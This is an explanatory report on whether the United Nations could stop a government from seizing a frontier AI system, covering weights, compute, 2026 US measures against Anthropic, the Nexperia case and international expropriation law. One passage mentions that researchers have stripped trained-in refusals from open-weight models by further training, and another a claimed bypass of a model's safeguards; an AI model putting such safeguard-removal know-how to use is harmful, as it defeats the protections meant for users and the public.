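# Could the United Nations stop a government from seizing an AI system?

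## What counts as seizing an AI system, and what is the United Nations?

A government seizes an AI system when it takes control of the system from the company that developed or owns it. It may buy or confiscate the company, force the company to provide access, restrict by law who may use the system, or steal the system. The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945, is the organisation to which almost every state belongs, and its first stated purpose is to maintain international peace and security. The question of whether the UN could stop such a seizure is recent, and it arises because a handful of companies, in very few countries, now hold systems that governments regard as strategic.

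The most capable general-purpose AI models are called frontier models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), about 90 per cent of the computing power behind them is in the United States and China. A scientific panel that the UN set up to assess AI reached the same total, with the United States holding 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent (UN News, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, gives those shares for May 2025, so the split may have changed since. The panel also counted 59 notable models produced by US institutions in 2025, 35 by Chinese institutions and 13 by the rest of the world, according to Onmanorama (2026).

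Governments want these models for cyber operations, intelligence, military planning and economic management, and they fear what others might do with them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes these motives as the background to a debate about nationalisation that has spread beyond specialists. In June 2026 Alex Karp, head of the US software company Palantir, said he had been warning fellow executives for six months that the state would nationalise their companies, Fortune (2026) reported. By the autumn Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was demanding nationalisation, and Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, was comparing ways for the US government to own parts of AI companies.

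### What there is to seize

An AI system in use consists of a file, the machines that run it, the people who know how to build its successor, and a service that customers reach over the internet. A government can take some of these without the others.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, the weights amount to a single computer file, and obtaining it is functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours. Once somebody has published them, nobody can "unrelease" them, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) puts it.

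Weights lose their value quickly, though. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, describes an imagined conflict between the US government and a developer. The government obtains an existing model, but within a quarter the model is no longer among the best, and within a year it may trail what capable hobbyists can run at home. The model also refuses some military and surveillance tasks because the developer trained the refusals into the weights, so the government has to force the developer to train a new version. The refusals are probably a smaller obstacle than the scenario suggests, and the model's ageing is harder to overcome. Outside researchers have removed refusals from many models whose weights they held, with modest extra training.

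Compute, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres that house them, is easier for a state to find and hold. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that compute is a physical good, so officials can see it far more easily than software, which can be copied endlessly. But a government that takes over a developer does not automatically get the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By Epoch AI's count, five large technology companies owned 71 per cent of all AI compute at that date. The US government would have to deal with these companies as well as the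 developer, but they are all under its jurisdiction. Any other government that seized a developer would face a serious gap in its access to compute.

A seized data centre would still need new chips over time. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI (2026). A government could repurpose an existing data centre in weeks, jhallard estimates, while new chip orders take months or years.

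A government can replace a company's board and chief executive, but it cannot confiscate what researchers know and have never written down, make them stay, or make them work as hard under managers they dislike. jhallard rests most of the case against nationalisation on this point. The essay's example is Meta, the owner of Facebook, which hired away top researchers for tens of millions of dollars each but still had not rejoined the leaders when the essay appeared in early 2026. jhallard acknowledges that the protection may not last. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research would be much more like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments have long experience of controlling.

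The running service, by contrast, gives a government power over everyone who depends on it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this power with two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state that controls the hub of a network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) and watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). It can do both without understanding how the model works or owning any chips. The drawback comes later, when customers who fear being cut off look for another supplier.

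A government therefore needs to take different things depending on its goal. Controlling the service is enough to deny a model to foreigners. To use a model now, the government needs the weights and enough compute to run them. To stay at the frontier, it also needs new chips and willing staff, which are the hardest to obtain by compulsion.

### Five forms of seizure

In order of severity, a government can proceed in these ways:

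1. It can restrict by law who may use the system, leaving the developer as owner. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person.
2. It can compel access, or requisition the system, which means using it on the state's terms without taking ownership. President Truman did this to US steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War.
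3. It can acquire a controlling share, enough stock or board seats to direct the company. The US government's recent stake in the chipmaker Intel shows the route, although it is a minority holding and Intel agreed to it.
4. It can nationalise the developer outright, taking the whole firm into state ownership. Iran did this to its British-run oil industry in 1951; no government is known to have done it to a frontier AI developer.
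5. It can take a system that belongs to another state or to that state's companies, by armed force, by stealing the weights, or by occupying a data centre on its own soil. A foreign state's theft of a US company's model is the case that *Certified Safe* treats as the most worrying.

The ranking is based on how much the government takes from the owner. A measure that takes less from the owner can still have a greater effect on the rest of the world. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the licence order led Anthropic to switch the models off for everybody, because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. If the government had instead bought a majority of the company's shares, foreign customers might not have been affected at all.

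This report counts a licensing order as seizure, although in ordinary speech it would be called regulation. The wide definition is useful because governments seldom need the extreme measures. The Cairo Review places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum that begins with reporting duties and rules on access, and expects Washington to move along it in stages. It also says that Beijing can use model registration, procurement, allocation of compute and party channels inside firms to make a private laboratory serve the state "without changing the nameplate on the door". An international rule that forbade only nationalisation would not cover most of these measures.

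### At home and across a border

The law depends on whose system the government takes, and where. A government that takes a system from a company on its own territory is using every state's power over people and property there. The owner's first remedy is in that state's courts, and it can be a strong one. The US Supreme Court held Truman's seizure of the steel mills unlawful, as described in Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, gives the organisation no authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The only exception is for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace.

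An armed raid on a data centre in another country falls under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids the use of force against another state's territory. Copying weights over a network is harder to classify, because no soldier crosses a border and the owner still has the file afterwards. If a government takes over a foreign company's data centre within its own borders, rules protecting foreign owners may apply even though it has not entered another state's territory.

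A seizure at home can still do damage abroad. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Such harm gives other states a reason to complain to the UN, but it does not by itself make the seizure unlawful.

### The organs of the United Nations

Only states can be members of the UN. Its Charter establishes six principal organs, four of which matter for a seizure, and links the UN to separate bodies called specialised agencies.

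| Body | What it is | Can it bind a state? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council | Fifteen states with primary responsibility for peace and security; China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently | Yes. All members agree to carry out its decisions |
| General Assembly | All member states, with one vote each | Not on a seizure. It can discuss and recommend; its binding decisions concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget |
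| Secretary-General | The UN's chief official | No. The holder can warn, mediate and bring a matter to the Security Council |
| International Court of Justice | The UN's principal court, for disputes between states | Yes, but only the states that are parties to the case, and only if they have accepted its jurisdiction |
| Specialised agencies | Organisations with their own treaties, such as the International Telecommunication Union | Only as far as the agency's own treaty allows |

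Even the Security Council's resolutions are not all binding, because many only make recommendations. When the Council makes a decision, the duty to comply comes from Article 25, whether or not the resolution cites it. The United Nations' own record of its practice lists four resolutions between 1985 and 1999 that expressly invoked the article. Three of them stressed Iraq's obligation to comply, and these repeated reminders suggest that a government may not obey a decision even when it is binding.

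The court depends on the Security Council too. If a state ignores a judgment, Article 94 allows the other state in the case to turn to the Council, whose fifteen member governments may recommend or order steps to enforce it.

The Secretary-General has little power beyond speaking publicly. António Guterres, who leaves the post at the end of December 2026, told the Security Council on 24 November that accountability must also reach the companies that build AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A day earlier, in Barbados, he said that power was passing from states to a small number of companies and people, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were "not adequately equipped" for the change, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He was appealing to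 governments and had no power to instruct them or companies.

The UN has no direct authority over companies. The Security Council can name a company in a sanctions resolution, but member states have to freeze the accounts and stop the shipments. Any UN measure aimed at an AI developer would normally have to be carried out by the host state, meaning the state where the developer, the weights or the data centres are. When a government seizes an AI system at home, that government is also the host state.

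In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would suit AI poorly, partly because companies lead in AI while a few governments dominate nuclear technology. A seizure would weaken that objection by putting the system in the hands of a government, which the UN can at least address. But a government that had just judged the system too important to leave with a company would be unlikely to welcome inspectors.

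### "Could" and "would"

Whether the UN could stop a seizure depends on its legal power and practical means, while whether it would depends on how governments vote and what they stand to gain or lose. The General Assembly might condemn a seizure by a large majority, but the government concerned would have no duty to change anything. The Security Council could order that government to stop if it first found a threat to the peace. However, the United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, are permanent members, and either could veto the order.

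Enforcement can fail in practice even where the law and the votes are in place. A government ordered to return stolen weights can deliver the file and keep a copy, and an inspector would have no simple way to prove that it had. The return of a seized canal is easier to verify, because ships' captains will know the same day who is running it.

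## How far have governments already gone in taking control of AI systems?

No government has openly nationalised a frontier developer, but several have taken milder steps, and the United States has gone furthest. Between February and June 2026 it threatened to make Anthropic supply its models on the government's terms, barred the company from military contracts when Anthropic refused, and then issued the licensing order that led to the worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's two best models. The Netherlands took control of a Chinese-owned chipmaker in 2025, and China has drafted export controls on its own AI technology since the US actions. Officials mostly relied on laws written for other purposes, and much of the argument since has been about how much those laws allow.

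### The Netherlands and Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers buy in enormous numbers, not AI systems. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before, which let him block or reverse the company's decisions. He said he feared that its management was moving know-how and production out of Europe. Within days, at the request of some of Nexperia's own managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive and placed almost all the shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer run it. The minister's order is closest to a requisition, and the court's measures temporarily gave it much of the effect of a controlling share.

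China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, where the company packages most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries were soon short of parts. On 19 November the minister suspended his order after talks with Beijing, although the court's measures stayed in place. China moved him by withholding chips that Dutch and German factories needed, and few countries have comparable leverage over the United States in AI.

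### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Anthropic had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude, its AI model, without the restrictions.

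The act dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers it gives the president. Under the priority power, the government can require a company to fill a defence order for an existing product before anyone else's. Officials use this power regularly, including for software, and nobody in this dispute questioned it. The allocation power, together with a power to make companies accept contracts, goes much further. It lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper in the 1950s and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but the courts have barely tested its limits.

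Whether it extended to Anthropic depended on what counts as a new product. The government could argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same model, with the same weights, on different contract terms. Anthropic could reply that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, and that the regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government here. The government would have a weaker case for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, the Supreme Court has been sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague statutes, and Anthropic could argue that the government was compelling it to express values it rejects. In jhallard's imagined conflict, the government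 has to demand retraining.

An order under the act would have been a clear case of compelled access, but Hegseth chose the other penalty. As Rozenshtein points out, Hegseth did not need a winning legal case if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour, and other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the department's terms. Congress had extended the act only through September 2026, so any later threat of this kind depends on renewal.

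### The blacklisting and the courts

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. In early March the Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The government was refusing the product and left the company in control of it, so this was not a seizure. But it punished Anthropic for refusing access on the government's terms, and a developer that expects such a punishment may voluntarily hand over what the state could not lawfully take.

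Two courts have reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair procedure. She relied largely on the government's own record. Its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also saw a contradiction between Hegseth's two threats, because a company essential enough to commandeer under the Defense Production Act could hardly also be a saboteur. Lin also blocked the wider bans by Trump and Hegseth.

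A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national-security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The rulings concern different statutes, but the judges also saw the danger differently. Lin relied on the undisputed fact that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military is running it, while the appeals court worried about what the company might build into the model beforehand.

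Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its contracts. The court had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case ran, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. A government is most likely to want control of an AI system during such a conflict, when its courts are least inclined to stop it.

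### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might exploit the models, Reuters (2026) reported. The immediate trigger seems to have been a claim that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration the company had seen turned up only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process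 set out in statute.

The Commerce Department gave the order in an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs an export licence. The department had regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick claimed authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and under a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in listed countries. That regulation is hard to reconcile with an order covering every foreigner in the world.

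A more basic problem was that export law covers sending a controlled item abroad or releasing technology to a foreigner, and a person who types a question into Fable receives only an answer. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The government's best reply is that access could be almost as good as possession because of distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations do not treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.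 The essay accepts, however, that handing over a model's weights probably would count as releasing technology, so a narrower order about weights would have been much easier to defend.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce began to relax the order before any ruling, allowing Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations on 26 June and withdrawing the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. DW reported that the company had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government. Commerce kept the right to bring the licences back, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal also gave the government grounds to argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Although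 the order took the form of a legal restriction, for over two weeks it took away a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used.

### How other governments reacted

Foreign politicians treated the shutdown as a warning about dependence. Two days later, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that figures in Britain, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure, and *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) found the same alarm in India. Within three days, France's official advisory council on AI published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note urging Europe to build its digital autonomy.

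The main collective discussion was among the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States. Their leaders privately discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, according to the Grenada Chronicle, and a European Union spokesman said that any solution should not discriminate against partners. Under such a scheme, the US government would decide who counts as trusted. The scheme would help Canada and France but not most UN members.

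These accounts describe no action by any UN body, including the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Secretary-General. Officials may have raised the matter privately without the press reporting it. But the governments that complained had quicker routes than the UN, and the order lasted less than three weeks. It is also unclear how much of a grievance they had. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that Washington had probably not set out to cut off Europe, and that the order covered foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

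### Equity stakes

Trump also spoke in June 2026 about the government taking equity in AI companies. His administration had already acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, paying largely with grants the company was already due to receive. It took no board seat, but a holding like that gives the state a share of the profits and some informal influence.

A "golden share" would give the government more power for less money. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government obtained a special share that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad or closing plants. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of new models or the sale of weights without buying the company or changing its management. If the developer agreed to this, perhaps in exchange for contracts or permits,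 a court would have little to review and another country would have even less to challenge.

### The unpublished licensing framework

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI that took a different approach. It told the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Officials were to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could still come to feel obliged to follow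 the arrangements.

The US government appears to have taken some control over who can use new AI models. At its request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model in June to a small group of partners. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that by mid-July officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. But a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had completed its AI framework by the August deadline but would not disclose the contents. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework by September, while most open-source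 developers had not. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework that month.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. One question Conner raises is whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute test the model's safeguards alongside US officials. If the US government now decides who may see a model before release, the British institute needs its consent to examine American systems, and so would any inspectors the UN might appoint. Whether the framework counts as a legal restriction depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part. No company is known to have declined, and after February and June few would expect one to refuse without being punished.

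### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

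The Chinese draft is also a legal restriction, but it does nearly the opposite of the June order in the United States. Lutnick cut off the service, while the draft would leave the service running and control the technology behind it. Foreign customers would notice less, but a government that hoped to run a restricted Chinese model on its own computers, out of reach of both Beijing and Washington, would need Beijing's permission.

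### The steel mills and the duty to pay

American law limits how much further a president could go without Congress. Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, hours before a strike that he feared would cut supplies to the troops in Korea, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants during labour disputes.

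Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided. By that test, an order under the Defense Production Act could be fairly secure if the act covers the demand. A presidential decree nationalising Anthropic or OpenAI would have a very weak legal basis. The act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. *Youngstown* does not, however, prevent Congress from passing a law to authorise nationalisation.

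If the US government seized an AI system, it would have to pay the owner. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", normally the market value, when the state takes private property for public use. In 1984 the Supreme Court held, in a case about the pesticide maker Monsanto, that trade secrets can count as property under this rule, and model weights would probably qualify. Investors value the leading developers at hundreds of billions of dollars. By contrast, a regulation that leaves the owner in possession seldom requires payment, even when it destroys much of the company's business. The June order needed no appropriation from Congress. This difference in cost is probably one reason why governments restrict access to models rather than buy the companies that make them. If the owner is foreign, international rules on expropriation may also require payment.

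American law gives these protections to owners, not to foreign users who lose access. A Chinese developer has no comparably independent court to turn to.

### The arguments over nationalisation

Supporters of greater state control first point to the military's dependence on AI suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier critical to the military should not keep control over lawful uses of its technology. This supports controlling how the armed forces use a model, which a government could do through contracts or compelled access. The case for taking over the developer itself rests more on security and legitimacy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that start-ups could not protect their weights from foreign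 spies, and that a technology able to decide wars belongs under the same chain of command as the armed forces. Aschenbrenner expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Others object to leaving such decisions to unelected executives.

Opponents doubt that a state could run a frontier developer well because, as jhallard argues, researchers can leave and a seized model soon falls behind. They also fear what a successful takeover would do to the balance of power. In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the leading Western developers into a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would put so much power in so few hands. The events of February 2026 lend that worry some support. Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a separate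 company with its own lawyers and income. The managers of a state laboratory could have resigned, but not sued the Defense Department over the model.

Supporters can answer that this independence is the problem, since a private company was setting conditions on national defence. Amodei acknowledged during the dispute that military decisions belong to the government. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a person is more afraid of a reckless or poorly guarded company, or of a government with nobody left to refuse it. Supervision under a published statute, which Anthropic said it wanted, would partly address both fears, but the public cannot read the current US framework.

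## Does international law forbid a state to seize an AI system?

No general rule of international law forbids a government from taking over an AI developer on its own territory. The rules that apply mostly require it to compensate foreign owners, while domestic owners must rely on their own country's courts. Taking a system from another state by armed force is unlawful. Governments disagree about which rules, if any, a state breaks by stealing model weights over a network.

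### Seizure as a domestic matter

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter keeps the UN out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it does not make a seizure lawful. A government that has promised by treaty to compensate foreign investors for seized property still owes them the money, and their home state can pursue the breach without any UN body intervening.

The boundary of domestic jurisdiction also changes over time. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, advised that it depends on the development of international relations. Once a government has accepted international obligations on a subject, it can no longer call that subject purely its own affair. States have accepted thousands of obligations about foreign investment and very few about AI. Article 2(7) has not prevented the UN from discussing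 matters that states consider internal. The General Assembly condemned apartheid for decades, although South Africa objected that its racial laws were an internal matter. The Assembly could debate a seizure in the same way, but unless the Security Council used the Chapter VII exception, the UN could do little more than criticise a government that nationalised its own AI industry.

### The General Assembly on nationalisation

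The General Assembly has defended nationalisation. After decolonisation, many new states wanted control of mines and oilfields that foreign companies had acquired under colonial rule. The Assembly responded in December 1962 by adopting *Resolution 1803 (XVII)* by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to the UN's record of *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962). Paragraph 4 allows nationalisation, expropriation and requisition for reasons of public utility, security or the national interest. The state must pay the owner "appropriate compensation" under its own rules and international law. An owner who disputes the amount must first use the national courts, and the case can go to arbitration or an international court only if the parties agree.

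The resolution concerns "natural wealth and resources", so it does not cover software. A data centre's land and water might qualify, but a government seizing a model is not after those. This gap makes little practical difference because the resolution is a recommendation, which lawyers cite mainly as evidence of customary law. Customary law consists of rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as binding, and its conditions for expropriation apply to every kind of property.

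Developing countries soon wanted better terms. In 1973 the Assembly affirmed, in another resolution on *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources*, that each state could determine the amount of "possible compensation". A year later it adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, *Resolution 3281 (XXIX)*. Article 2 covers all of a state's "wealth, natural resources and economic activities", which would include an AI company. A state that seizes property "should" pay compensation, taking into account its own laws and any circumstances it considers pertinent. Its own courts settle any dispute unless the states concerned agree otherwise. The drafters dropped the earlier requirement that compensation accord with international law.

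The United States had long insisted on "prompt, adequate and effective" payment, the formula Secretary of State Cordell Hull pressed on Mexico in 1938. The Assembly adopted the 1974 Charter over vigorous American objections, by 120 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions (Brower, 1975, *The Charter of Economic Rights*). Britain and West Germany also voted against it, and France, Japan and the Netherlands abstained. These countries supplied much of the world's foreign investment, and their refusal to support the Charter has counted heavily against treating Article 2 as law. When the arbitrator René-Jean Dupuy decided Texaco's claim against Libya in 1977, he accepted the 1962 resolution as a statement of customary law but rejected the 1974 text as one. The 1974 text would nevertheless suit the United States better than Hull's formula if it nationalised a laboratory with foreign shareholders today.

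### When the owners are foreign

Under customary law, a state that expropriates foreign property must act for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with compensation. National security would nearly always count as a public purpose. The compensation requirement would be harder to meet because the leading developers are worth so much.

International law, like American law, usually does not require a state to pay compensation for ordinary regulation. In *Certain Iranian Assets (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2023), the International Court of Justice accepted that good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation to protect public welfare is not expropriation. The case concerned US laws that let victims of terrorism collect court awards against Iran from Iranian companies. The Court found these laws unreasonable because they made companies pay for acts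 in which they did not appear to have been involved, so it treated their application as an unlawful taking, by eleven votes to four. According to IISD's *ICJ delivers its merits judgment in Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), investment arbitrators are likely to take note because the Court was interpreting phrases that appear in many investment treaties.

*Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) reports that states have concluded more than 2,500 such treaties. Most let a foreign investor bring a claim directly against the government before independent arbitrators. The investor must first show that it made an investment in that state's territory, which usually means contributing money or other assets for some duration and at some risk. A data centre would probably qualify, but serving customers only over the internet might not. No tribunal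 has settled whether data alone can be an investment.

If a government copies a model's weights from a foreign company's data centre, the company still has its file, so it is harder to show that the government took anything. The company could argue that a trade secret is valuable only while others lack it, so copying the secret takes most of its value, but there is little arbitral precedent for this. Technology companies have brought few treaty claims so far, with mixed results.

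Many treaties also contain a security exception. Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to close its Canadian business because of the risk of espionage, and Hikvision has threatened a claim under the Canada–China investment treaty, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. How far arbitrators can review a security measure depends on the wording of the exception. Where a treaty excuses measures "necessary" for essential security, arbitrators can judge whether the measure was necessary. In a dispute over satellite spectrum that India had taken back from a company called Devas, the tribunal accepted the security argument for 60 per cent of the spectrum and found an expropriation of the rest. The free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea instead excuses whatever a government itself "considers" necessary, and a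 footnote requires arbitrators to accept the exception once a government invokes it. A Korean investor in a nationalised American laboratory could therefore start an arbitration and lose it because the US government invoked the exception.

Nexperia may be the closest test. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has reportedly given notice of a claim under the China–Netherlands investment treaty, which starts a six-month cooling-off period, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*. Wingtech puts the damage at more than $8 billion, though lawyers doubt that it will recover the full sum, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. Two facts clearly help the Dutch defence. The minister's order could last no more than a year, as Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* explains, and he suspended it well before then. The longer-lasting measures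 came from a court, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) stresses that the judges acted independently. In the Iranian case, the International Court held that a court order against property is not a taking unless something about it is unlawful, so Wingtech would probably have to show that the Dutch court's measures were unlawful in some way.

Even an investor that wins normally receives money rather than the return of its company. Dupuy ordered Libya to restore Texaco's oil concessions, but Libya never did, and the dispute ended with a settlement paid in crude oil. Wingtech has also sued in China, whose courts cannot command the Dutch government but could order remedies against Nexperia's Chinese operations, according to The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure*. The threat of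 those remedies may be more useful than an award to an owner that wants control back.

### The requisitioned factory in Palermo

*Elettronica Sicula S.p.A. (ELSI)* (1989), a case the United States brought against Italy at the International Court of Justice, shows how difficult it is to win a claim over a temporary seizure. The American company Raytheon and its subsidiary owned ELSI, an electronics maker in Palermo with just under 900 workers and debts it could not cover. In March 1968 they decided to close the plant and sell its assets in an orderly way. They posted dismissal letters on 29 March. On 1 April the mayor of Palermo requisitioned the plant for six months, and by the end of the month ELSI had filed for bankruptcy, blaming the requisition.

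The Italian prefect annulled the order as unlawful 16 months after ELSI appealed, and an Italian court awarded damages for the loss of the plant's use. But the bankruptcy left nothing for the American owners. The United States took up their case in 1987 under a 1948 treaty with Italy and lost by four votes to one in July 1989, 21 years after the requisition.

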